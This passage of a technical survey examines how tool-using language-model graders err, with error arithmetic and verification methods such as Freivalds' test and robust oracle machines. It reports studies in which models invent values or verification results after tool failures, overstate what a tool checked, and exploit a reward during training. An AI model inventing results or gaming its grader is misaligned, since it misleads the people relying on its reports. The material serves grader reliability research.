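The calculator results are more informative about encoding, because a calculator is exact but the model has to choose the calculation and write a valid expression. When the task was to multiply given numbers, calculator use rarely did harm. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, the results were mixed. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator for 97% of the problems and solved 2%. When Wu and colleagues limited calculator use to 20% of the problems, the model solved 14%. The calculator's arithmetic can't explain this, so the model must have written the wrong expressions, failed to use the results, or both. The researchers did not measure these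 errors separately.

This lack of separate measurements is typical. Routing is easy to count because a program can detect whether a call took place, but somebody has to judge whether each query expressed the question to count encoding errors. The best measurements of encoding errors come from translation into Lean, where researchers can compare a formal statement with a trusted one.

### From solving tasks to grading them

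These models often misjudged when to call a tool, but nearly all of them were solving tasks rather than grading, so the error rates may differ for graders.

Deciding when to call a tool could be easier for a grader than for a writer, because the grader can see the candidate text. If a report contains the claim "visits rose by 12%", the grader can see what to recompute, whereas someone writing the report has to think of the calculation. But a wrong calculation that is fluently written could also lead the grader to skip the check. The grader also has to choose which claims to check, and a model that reliably uses a calculator for a single sum might still pick the wrong three claims out of thirty.

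The need for a tool can also differ between finding an answer and checking it. A model may need a tool to find the factors of a large number but not to multiply two proposed factors.

Cheng and colleagues' method could be adapted to measure how often a grader recognises that it needs a tool. A researcher would have the grader judge each candidate ten times without tools, and count it as needing a tool for that candidate if any verdict was wrong. The researcher would then give the grader the tools and see how often it recognised the need. Direct evidence on graders is scarce, but when ARBITER was rewarded only for its verdicts, it tended to reject programs without running them, which shows that training can discourage necessary calls.

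### Choosing the checks in advance

A developer can avoid some of these errors by deciding on the checks before any candidate arrives. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, describe a system that learns a small set of Python checks from model outputs that already have labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes several initial sets of checks. Each check returns true or false, and by default an output must pass all of them.
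2. The system runs each set on the labelled outputs and selects a promising one to improve.
3. A language model acting as a critic looks at examples of false acceptances and false rejections and suggests changes. Another call to the model writes up to three revised sets.
4. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set that best predicts the labels, preferring the smaller set when scores are close.

In the second step, the system selects the set with the highest value of

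F1 + α√(log(1+T)/(1+t)) − βm + γb.

F1 measures how well the checks predict the labels. T is the number of selections so far, and t is how often the system has already selected this set, so the square root favours sets selected less often. The number of checks is m, and b is 1 if the set is right on more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the incorrect ones, and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ differ between tasks.

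The final sets had between one and six checks. The table shows the highest F1 score on each benchmark for outputs by GPT-4.1, and the score of the same checks on outputs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Benchmark | First draft | After the search | Same checks, other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (function calls) | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
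| IFBench (following instructions) | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Some first drafts of the checks were probably useless. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, and a check that rejected every answer would score exactly 38.8 if F1 is the average over correct and incorrect answers. The search improved most sets of checks, but not all of them worked well on another model's outputs. GPT-5.4's checks for ComplexFuncBench scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs but only 49.7 on Gemini's, no better than GPT-5.4's first draft. The scores on GPT-4.1's outputs may also be too high, because the search used labelled outputs from GPT-4.1.

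The checks can't contain the reference answers, so they mostly test for signs of correctness, such as the right format or agreement between parts of the answer. A wrong answer can have all these signs, and a model trained against the checks might learn to produce such answers.

With fixed checks, the grader can't forget to call a tool, and a person can review the code once for all candidates. But a language model still does part of the encoding. Before the checks run, it reads each output and extracts the fields they need, such as the final answer or the equations. If it extracts the wrong number, the checks will test that number. The argument about informal requests also still applies, because the system never establishes what the task means. It fits the checks to labels that somebody assigned based on their own understanding of the task.

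Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave GPT-4.1 the checks as tools and told it to try at least one on a draft before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench.

### Which requirements belong in code?

Tam and colleagues recommend using code to enforce any structural requirement that a rule can test exactly, instead of leaving it to a language model's preferences. They reached this conclusion after a training run went wrong.

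In that run, a model wrote Python functions and schemas describing them. Each schema had to name a function that existed in the code. A fixed program gave no reward if the function was missing, while the language model that judged quality was set up only to halve its score. The share of outputs that failed the structural check fell to 2.6% by the fifth training step, then jumped to 23.9% at the sixth and 28.6% at the seventh. In one failure, the schema referred to `find_lcm`, but the code had no top-level function with that name.

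The paper gives two conflicting explanations. In the first, outputs with a missing function still received half of the judge's score, which rewarded the model for broken tools. In the second, the system discarded these outputs before the judge scored them. In that case, the model more likely learned from successful outputs that code with many helper functions scores well, and began omitting the required name. The paper reports a single run without a controlled comparison, so the cause remains uncertain.

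The researchers' advice is sensible under either explanation. They suggest counting the judge's score only when the output passes the structural checks. Points for style should not offset a violation of an absolute requirement. The researchers also suggest recording each type of violation separately, because the average reward looked healthy until just before the failure.

For the library report, code could check that the script runs on the council's file and that the report includes a recommendation under the required heading. The language model would judge whether the argument is convincing. But if the council didn't ask for a particular heading, a check for one would reject every good report that lacks it.

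## How do graders misread or ignore what a tool returns?

Turing's oracle machine moves to one of two fixed configurations, depending on the oracle's answer. A language model grader receives a tool's answer as more text and can continue in any way, so it can reach a wrong verdict even when it chose its query well and the tool answered correctly.

Suppose a grader is checking the report on the library's Sunday opening. It can misuse a tool's output in four ways:

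| Failure | What happens in the tool | What the grader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a correct result | Python calculates that weekly visits rose by 12%, as the report states | The grader prefers its own rough estimate of 10% and marks the figure as wrong |
| Accepting a wrong result | A web search returns an outdated page with the old opening time | The grader marks the report's correct time as wrong |
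| Inventing a result | The report's script times out | The grader writes that the script ran without errors |
| Drawing an unsupported conclusion | The script handles 50 test files without a crash, so there is "no counterexample found" | The grader writes that the script is correct |

An ideal oracle never returns a wrong result, but a real grader can get one from an unreliable source or from running its own faulty program in Python. In the second case, the grader overlooks that passing tests can't prove a program correct.

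Most of the measurements below come from models that solve problems or carry out tasks. Graders may have different error rates, and only a few studies test graders directly.

### Ignoring a correct result

In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models that solve mathematics problems with Python. One problem was to find a², where a is the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model's code returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning. It could have ruled out 18 by substituting x = 4, which gives the point (4, −1), whose squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17.

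The researchers used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the reasoning contradicted the output of the code, and in over half of these conflicts the model that wrote the solution kept to its reasoning. For every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of the errors were wrong answers given after the code had returned the correct result. At that 15% rate, a model that gets 45 of 100 answers wrong would get about seven of them wrong this way.

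The count may be somewhat too high. The audit checked only whether the code's result was correct, so the count could include answers that the model copied from the code but wrote in the wrong format. The instructions may also have encouraged some models to ignore their tools. One prompt described the code's result as "only auxiliary, you can choose to believe or not believe it".

Xu, Ji and colleagues propose a remedy based on the model's confidence in its code. For a program of n tokens, let pᵢ be the highest probability that the model assigned to any token at position i. The confidence score is the geometric mean

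C = (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(1/n).

If C is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence that urges the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one that suggests improving the code or reconsidering the reasoning.

This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for the eight models tested, without further training. The gains were uneven. SimpleTIR-7B, for example, went from 30.1% to 46.7% on the Minerva benchmark but only from 82.1% to 83.2% on MATH-500. Even with the inserted sentence, the models still ignored some correct results.

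A single uncertain choice in a program hardly affects the score. If the model gives 99 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one token 0.3, the score is still about 0.98, so the system instructs the model to rely on the result. In the library case, that one token could determine whether the program compares total visits or weekly averages.

A model can wrongly trust its memory about as often as it wrongly trusts a tool. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had seven older models answer questions once from memory alone and once with tools alone. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of questions, and those of a model with eight billion parameters differed on 83.2%. They then gave each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. By the paper's definitions, GPT-4o chose its memory in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool-based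 answer was right, and the tool-based answer in 41.7% of the cases where only its memory was right. Choosing at random would give 50% for both. The paper also describes these measures in a second way that doesn't match the definitions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Adopting a wrong result

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language agents, which answer questions about images and can call tools that read text or detect objects. The researchers asked the agents for their best answer just before and after each call. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one and 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one.

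Liu and colleagues had another model check a sample of tool outputs against the images to find out how often faulty tools led the agent to abandon a right answer. In 309 cases, the output was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). They call this a rough estimate because two runs of the checking model disagreed about 35% of the outputs.

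The agent was much less steady when the tool's output directly contradicted the image. For objects that were definitely visible, the researchers inserted a message saying the detector had found none. The agent's average probability that the object was visible fell from 0.993 after a correct message to 0.142 after the false one. A prompt telling the agent to distrust outputs that contradict the image raised the second figure to 0.461. The researchers conclude that withholding a doubtful output from the agent may be safer than asking the agent to discount it. Their system therefore decides before each call whether to run it, a form of routing.

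A test with a code interpreter is closer to most grading. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models arithmetic problems and altered the numbers that the interpreter printed. In the milder version, they multiplied or divided each number by a factor of up to 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems. The models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of cases, and in 33.5% of cases where they could usually solve the problem without the interpreter. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the interpreter, but gave the altered number for 60.2% of those it could solve. Muse Glimmer did so for only 4.7% of those it could solve.

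The models often had enough information to avoid the error. When Qwen3-235B adopted a false number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and contained the correct value 64.2% of the time. But across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false results from search or code included a warning to the user. Six models adopted 40.2% of false numbers when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output.

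Python normally prints numbers correctly, so a model that follows its output will usually be right. A grader is more likely to be misled when Python correctly runs a program that contains a mistake. A conflict between the output and the grader's own estimate is then a useful warning that the program should be rechecked.

Search results can be false. When Yang and colleagues planted plausible false answers in them, the models adopted 68.0% of those answers. On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted about half.

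### Would more trust in tools help?

Telling a model to trust its tools should make it ignore fewer correct results but adopt more wrong ones. Telling it to be sceptical should have the reverse effect. Which instruction is better depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the model.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri found that when a model's tool-based answer conflicts with its answer from memory, which one is more often right depends on the model. For GPT-4o, the tool-based answer was right 51% of the time and the answer from memory 19%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 31% and 43%. In the remaining cases, both were wrong. Always following the tool would therefore help GPT-4o and harm Qwen2.5-72B.

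Xu, Ji and colleagues found the same tension when they varied their confidence threshold. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the system always prompted the model to accept the result, and also when it was so high that the system always prompted the model to reconsider. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well.

Yang and colleagues tested prompts on six models. The table shows the share of false results the models adopted, and their accuracy when the tool worked properly:

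| Prompt | Search: false results adopted | Search: accuracy with correct results | Code: false results adopted | Code: accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% | 99.9% |

With search, comparing results with prior knowledge prevented the most false answers but also lowered accuracy when the results were correct. This comparison didn't lower it with code, probably because the models could do most of this arithmetic themselves. Making more calls lowered accuracy on correct results little or not at all with either tool, but the models still adopted most of the false search results.

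Repeating a call can also throw away good evidence. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a check that requests two results for each query and accepts the result only if the two share enough words. When 30% of results were corrupt, the check accepted results for 527 of 1,043 queries, close to the 49% expected if both results had to be sound (0.7 × 0.7). No corrupt results got through. The check improved a Qwen model's answers by 0.5 to 5.9 points, depending on the corruption rate, but worsened a Llama model's by 1.7 to 4.8 points. It would also fail to catch an error in a Python program, which normally prints the same wrong number both times.

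### Inventing a result after a failed call

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when a tool returns nothing usable. Each query asked for a fictional value, such as a bank balance, that the model could get only from the tool. The tool always failed. In a signalled failure, it returned "status: error". In an unsignalled failure, it returned "status: ok" with a missing, damaged or outdated value.

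The researchers call an answer dishonest if it presents a value that the tool's output can't support, or refuses for a false reason, such as a privacy policy that doesn't exist. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's value:

| Failure | Type | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | Unsignalled | 45.3% |
| Value replaced by nonsense characters | Unsignalled | 23.3% |
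| Outdated or unavailable value | Unsignalled | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | Unsignalled | 14.0% |
| Empty result | Unsignalled | 8.1% |
| Output cut off before the value | Unsignalled | 3.5% |
| Server error | Signalled | 0.0% |
| Time-out | Signalled | 0.0% |

The overall rate was 14.10%, and the rate for unsignalled failures alone was 18.8%. Under the other prompts in this comparison, signalled failures led to dishonest answers at most 1.2% of the time. Almost all the dishonest answers presented a value, but the model had not always made it up. The category also includes answers that passed on the damaged text, such as a balance of "#Zx!!", without a warning.

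These results suggest that a grader will usually report an ordinary time-out correctly. It is more likely to make a mistake when, for example, a test runner looks in the wrong folder, finds no tests and prints "0 failures". That message is accurate, but it looks like a successful result.

Instructions to rely on tools can also make models more likely to make up values. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers 10.17% of the time when it was not told to base its answer on the tool's value. In three other models, adding that instruction raised the rate of unsupported values by 6 to 17 percentage points. However, Gemini's rate was 12.06% with a stricter version of the instruction, so the effect does not grow steadily as the wording gets stricter.

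A model can also invent the results of a check it never ran. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a disaster-relief task in which the agent had to verify that supplies were available before requesting them, but the researchers had removed the verification tool. One agent made up the results. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 instead reported that the tool was missing.

### What do graders conclude from incomplete output?

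*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested graders directly. It used a historical archive's research assistant, whose search tools worked but described their results badly. For the year 1920, one tool fetched 20 of 4,772 matching documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)". Another searched only the first million characters of a longer transcript, found no match, and printed that it had searched the full text.

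Jeffries wrote a false answer for each of 40 searches, for example that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three language models then judged whether the tool's output supported each answer, once with the original output and once with a version that described the search fully. Thirty of the false answers concerned the extent of a search, the number of results or an estimated page number. All three graders accepted every one of these 30 with the original output and rejected every one with the fuller version.

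The graders correctly read the statement that the tool had searched everything, but the statement was false. In the other case, the graders that accepted "exactly 20" drew a conclusion the output did not support, since "Found 20 document(s)" doesn't mean that no others exist. A grader makes a similar mistake when it treats "no counterexample found" as "correct".

In a further test, Jeffries selected 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. The table shows how often graders accepted them, depending on what they had to judge and whether they also received the missing facts:

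| Question | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking graders whether an answer was correct did not help when they saw only the tool's output, because they could not recover what it left out. Giving them the missing facts was also not enough if they were asked only whether the answer was supported.

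Full wording did not solve every problem. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and agents often gave a document number as a scan number. Three graders each judged ten false answers of this kind. They accepted the false answer in 18 of 30 verdicts when the output didn't label the number, and in 14 of 30 when it clearly labelled it as a document number. Jeffries chose cases from known faults in a single system, so these rates don't show how common such errors are. The full wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, and these may account for part of the improvement.

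A tool's name can also suggest that it checks more than it does. In another case from *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash called a tool named `verify_wellness_evidence`, then stated that the timestamps were verified and fully consistent. The problem with the evidence was that the recorded locations were physically implausible, and the tool did not check for that.

### Structured outputs

Sethi and colleagues used a structured output, which requires the model to fill in fixed fields. They told the model to begin its answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure. This reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the output, without naming a failed state, reduced them only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to giving an answer. For a grader, that alternative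 could be "no result", in addition to "correct" and "incorrect".

The model still has to decide whether the output is usable. Every call in this benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model discard a good result.

A grader's output format can also include a required field for evidence. ARBITER, the code grader trained by Deng and colleagues, must fill this field with a failing input for most rejections but leaves it empty when it accepts a candidate. This makes unsupported rejections easy to detect, but not unsupported acceptances.

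### Explicit failure codes

Since models handle signalled failures well, Sethi and colleagues suggest converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones before the model receives them, but they have not tested this. For a grader, a small program around the test runner could return an error if no tests ran, the output was cut off, or a required field was missing.

Jeffries similarly recommends that tool output show what the tool searched, whether it cut the list of results short, and which values are estimates. Labels did little to prevent confusion between document and scan numbers, so he suggests that code reject a number of the wrong kind.

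These measures require a developer to anticipate each failure. A wrapper can detect that a program printed nothing, but not that the program read the wrong column of the visitor file. The model must still judge whether a valid result answers the question about the candidate.

### Verdicts computed in code

The model can also leave the reading itself to a fixed rule:

```
if timed_out or tests_run == 0:
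    verdict = "no result"
elif failures > 0:
    verdict = "incorrect"
else:
    verdict = "no fault found"
```

This rule never ignores a failure, adds a result the tool didn't return, or turns "no fault found" into "correct". But if the language model wrote a bad test, the rule will produce a wrong verdict every time.

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) compares a language model with a fixed rule at classifying network traffic when some tools give corrupted labels. Both use a score from a separate check that indicates which label to trust. The fixed rule never adopted a corrupted label, but in one set-up the language model did so in 307 cases. The score favoured the correct label in all 307, yet in 88% of them the model's explanation cited the check as support for the corrupted one.

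*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a similar advantage in judging whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. Verdicts computed in code matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a language model's verdicts. But the model judged from screenshots while the code inspected the applications' state, so better evidence may explain much of the difference.

A fixed rule for reading a score can't select the correct label if that label isn't among the candidates. In the network study, one version of the system weighted each tool by its estimated reliability. When two tools had the same persistent fault, the correct label was among the two candidates in only 60% of the cases sent for checking.

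## How do the errors combine, and which can the grader detect?

A wrong candidate passes if the grader never sends it to a tool, sends the wrong query, gets an answer that misses the fault, misreads that answer, or ignores what it has read. Counting each false acceptance only under the first of these errors to occur gives five rates that add up to the total false acceptance rate.

### A sum over the five stages

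Take only the wrong candidates, and let:

- r be the share for which the grader calls a tool
- a be the share it accepts when it makes no call
- e be the share of calls whose query expresses the question faithfully
- x be the share of faithful queries for which the tool exposes the fault
- d be the share of exposed faults that the grader reads correctly
- v be the share of correctly read faults that lead to a rejection.

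The false acceptance rate is then

F = (1−r)a + r(1−e) + re(1−x) + rex(1−d) + rexd(1−v).

The five terms correspond to routing, encoding, execution, reading and the final verdict. The formula counts every error after a call as an acceptance. This is pessimistic because the grader may still reject a wrong candidate by chance after an incorrect query.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a grader calls the tool on 90% of wrong candidates and accepts 30% of the other wrong candidates. Its encoding is faithful 95% of the time, the tool exposes 98% of faults, and the grader reads the result correctly 97% of the time. It always acts on a fault it has read correctly, so v = 1.

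| Stage | Calculation | Wrong candidates accepted | Total if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 0.10 × 0.30 | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| Encoding | 0.90 × 0.05 | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| Execution | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.02 | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Reading | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.03 | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Final verdict | none | 0% | 11.7% |
| Total | | 11.7% | |

About 12% of wrong candidates pass, and the tool's own misses cause less than 2 percentage points of this. Even with a perfect oracle in place of the tool, the false acceptance rate would be about 10%. Perfect encoding would reduce it much more. Routing errors cause three points, but perfect routing, meaning a call for every candidate, would remove only two of them, because the extra calls could still fail at later steps, as the others do.

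The formula doesn't assume that the stages fail independently, since each rate applies only to the candidates that got through the earlier stages. But this means all the rates must come from the same grader and candidates. Researchers have measured missed calls and misread outputs in different models doing different tasks, so combining their rates could give a misleading total. A subtle fault may also be harder to notice, harder to express in a query and harder for the tool to expose.

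### How many accepted candidates are wrong?

A user usually sees only the candidates that passed, and wants to know how many of them are wrong. That number depends on how many candidates were wrong before grading.

Suppose the grader judges 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are correct, and passes 90% of the correct ones. It accepts 180 correct candidates and about 94 of the 800 wrong ones. About 34% of the accepted candidates are therefore wrong, although 89% of the grader's verdicts are right. In general, if a share p of the candidates is correct and the grader passes a share T of those, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is

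(1−p)F / ((1−p)F + pT).

With the same grader, the result changes a lot as p changes:

| Correct candidates | Accepted candidates that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% |
| 1 in 5 | 34% |
| 1 in 20 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 93% |

A grader tested on an even mix of correct and wrong answers can therefore look reliable but be nearly useless on problems where candidate answers are rarely correct. With a perfect tool, the 34% would fall only to 31%.

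### Choosing one candidate out of many

Developers often have a model write many candidates for a task and keep one that the grader accepts. If every candidate for every task had the same one-in-five chance of being correct, and the grader's errors were independent, writing many candidates would not raise the error rate, and the first to pass would still be wrong 34% of the time.

Real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose instead that the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others. With one candidate per task, the accepted candidates are again wrong 34% of the time. With ten candidates per task, almost every easy task produces an accepted answer. On a hard task, all ten candidates are wrong, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.883¹⁰, or about 71%. As a result, 74% of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts push this figure towards 80%, the share of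 tasks the model cannot solve, so acceptance eventually gives no information about whether an answer is right.

A similar problem arises when the grader scores many candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, because the grader is likely to have overrated it. Training on those scores makes the problem worse, as happened with the model that learned to submit a single "{".

Selection can still be worthwhile, as it was when ARBITER chose between programs, but a developer can't estimate how reliable the selected candidate is from the grader's error rate on single candidates.

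### What repetition buys

Suppose a grader is wrong 10% of the time, and a developer runs it five times on each candidate and takes the majority verdict. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five votes are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

The error rate falls from 10% to below 1%. Now suppose every run misjudges the same 4% of candidates, for example because the task's wording is confusing. On the other 96%, each run errs independently 6.25% of the time, so a single vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

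| Votes | Errors independent | Some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 25 | practically 0 | 4.0% |

Adding more votes can't reduce the error rate below 4%, and the votes are unanimous on the candidates that are still graded wrongly. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of confidence will be most confident about some of the errors that repetition can't remove.

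Repeating the whole judgement gives the language model another chance to call the tool, write the query and read the output, so it helps with occasional slips at those stages. Repeating only a Python call usually provides no new information.

Majority voting is also the wrong rule when a rejection comes with evidence. If one run finds a legal input for which a program's output violates the specification, the grader should reject the program even if four other runs found nothing.

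### Freivalds' test for matrix products

A language model's errors aren't guaranteed to be independent from one run to the next, unlike those of a randomised test, which draws new random numbers each time. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple test of this kind in 1977.

Suppose a candidate claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test takes 3n²:

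1. Choose a vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1 at random.
2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr and compare it with A(Br). If they differ, C is wrong.

For n = 1,000, this means three million multiplications instead of a billion. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, gives a small example of a wrong product. A and B are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so AB has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the candidate's C has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). The difference AB − C has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The wrong product passes the test when r = (1, 1), because the two entries of the first row cancel, and when r = (0, 0). The other two possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), expose the error.

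A wrong product passes each run with a probability of at most one half. If C is wrong, AB − C has a row with some non-zero entry q. If every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies q, changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's result by q, so the result can be zero for at most one of the two values. The probability that a wrong product passes 20 runs, each with a new random vector, is below one in a million, and the runs take 60 million multiplications in total.

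Drawing the random vector from a larger set makes each run less likely to miss a wrong product. *Maverick* (2026), which is about checking language model computations run by another party, uses random vectors over a finite field, such as the remainders modulo a prime, so the chance of a miss is at most one divided by the size of the field. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a version that builds the vector (r, r², …, rⁿ) from a single random number r. If the product is wrong, some row of the result is a non-zero polynomial in r of degree at most n, so the bound for random tests of polynomials applies.

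C can come from a faulty program or from a dishonest one with far more computing power than the checker, but the program must commit to C before it learns r. A program that knew r would be (1, 1) could submit the wrong matrix in Chen's example without being caught.

Checking a result does not always take less work than computing it. *Maverick* points out that the test takes about as much work as the computation itself when a matrix is multiplied by a single vector. Randomness also seems to matter for the test's speed. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reports that researchers had reduced the number of random bits to about log n, but had found no deterministic test that runs in close to n² steps. Chen claims to prove that, in exact real arithmetic, the number of operations in a deterministic test grows with the same exponent as in multiplying the matrices.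 Generative AI developed the core of that proof and Chen invites independent verification, so the proof still needs to be checked.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced a general notion of such a check. A program checker tests whether a program P gave the right answer on one input, and it may run P on other inputs to find out. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines a checker C for a program P and a problem π by two conditions:

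- If P solves π correctly on every input, C reports "correct" on every input.
- If P gives a wrong answer on input I, C reports "buggy" on I with very high probability.

If P is right on I but wrong elsewhere, the definition allows C to report either "buggy" or "correct". "Buggy" therefore means that P has a fault somewhere, and "correct" is evidence only that P is right on I.

The lecture uses Strassen's method as its motivating example. The method multiplies large matrices faster than the ordinary method, but it is more complicated and so easier to get wrong. Freivalds' test can check each product the fast program returns. Unlike other checkers, it never needs to run the program again.

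Suppose P decides whether two graphs are the same apart from the labels of their points, where a graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at each point, but they are different graphs. If P returns "different", the checker tests this answer as follows:

1. It tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, and shuffles that graph's labels at random.
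2. It runs P on the shuffled graph and the ring.
3. It reports a bug unless P returns "same" for a shuffled ring and "different" for shuffled triangles.

A correct P always passes. If both graphs are rings with different labels, "different" is the wrong answer. A shuffled copy of either graph is then a ring with random labels, so P cannot determine which graph the coin selected. Its answer matches the coin half the time, so its chance of passing all 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

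If P returns "same", the checker tries to match the points of the two graphs. It marks one point of the first graph, for instance by attaching a long tail of extra points, and tries the same mark on each point of the second until P returns "same" again. It repeats this with a different mark for every point, then uses the matching to compare the two graphs line by line. A correct P produces a matching that passes this comparison, and a false matching fails it even if P is faulty.

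The checker never has to solve the problem by itself. It also needs no expected output, which makes checkers attractive for a grader judging a candidate program.

The method has limits. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that a checker that reruns the program may take longer than the program did. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) mentions that the satisfiability of huge formulas described by small circuits doesn't seem to have a checker. A checker also needs a definition of the right answer that is separate from P. The archive of a billion documents had no such definition, because only the archive determined which documents contradicted the candidate.

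### Oracle machines that stay right with a bad oracle

When a program checker finds that a program is faulty, the user may be left without an answer. Uwe Schöning introduced robust oracle machines in 1985 as another way to deal with unreliable help. Cintioli's *Relativized Helping Operators* (2005) describes the setting Schöning had in mind, in which a machine can ask a human operator for advice. Good advice should make the machine faster, but its answer should be correct even if the advice is bad.

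A machine M that always halts is robust if it accepts the same inputs with every oracle. An oracle helps M if M runs in polynomial time with that oracle.

Suppose M has to decide whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90. It queries the oracle for the prime factors, and the oracle returns 83 and 97. M confirms that their product is 8,051 and that both are prime. Since 83 is below 90, the answer is yes. If the upper limit had been 80, the same two numbers would have established that the answer is no. If the oracle had returned 89 and 91, whose product is 8,099, M would have rejected them and tried every possible factor. For a number with hundreds of digits, that search would be impractically long, but its result would still be correct.

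Schöning proved that an oracle can help in this way with exactly the problems that are in both NP and co-NP, meaning that "yes" and "no" answers both have short witnesses.

One direction of the proof generalises the factoring example. M uses the oracle to build a witness bit by bit, checks it, and searches exhaustively if the check fails. For the other direction, suppose some oracle helps M. Then M reaches its verdict after polynomially many steps, so the list of oracle answers it received is short and can serve as a witness. Anyone can replay M with those answers. Because M is right with every oracle, the verdict must be right wherever the answers came from, provided that the list never gives two different answers to the same query.

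In 1987, Ker-I Ko studied a weaker requirement, in which the oracle has to make M fast only when the answer is yes. *Revisiting a result of Ko* (Cintioli and Silvestri, 1997) reports that the problems an oracle can help with in this one-sided way are exactly those in NP. For SAT, for example, the oracle can supply an assignment that makes the formula true, and M can check it quickly. If no such assignment exists, M may have to try every possible assignment.

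Interactive proofs are closely related to robust machines. University of Washington's *Lecture 16* defines interactive proofs using a randomised verifier that accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, whatever the oracle. An unhelpful oracle can still make this verifier reject a true claim, whereas a robust machine gives the right verdict on both true and false claims.

### Tools that return certificates

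A real grader can require a certificate with a tool's answer and give no result if the certificate is missing or fails the check, since it can't fall back on a search that might take centuries. Lean's kernel checks proof terms this way, whichever program found them.

Sometimes the answer is its own certificate. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* shows that an old version of Mathematica (4.2) returned 2 when asked to minimise x under the contradictory conditions x = 1 and x = 2. Substituting 2 into the first condition shows that the answer is wrong. The software could also have certified the correct answer, that no solution exists, by subtracting one equation from the other to get 0 = 1.

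*Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes a practical design close to a robust machine. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input of a given length, and proving that no shorter one exists takes a very large search. The researchers logged about 70 million pieces of evidence from that search in a 27 GB file. They built a checker that has a machine-checked proof of soundness and uses the file as an untrusted oracle. Skipping the search made the check several orders of magnitude faster. An error in the file can't cause the checker to accept a false result.

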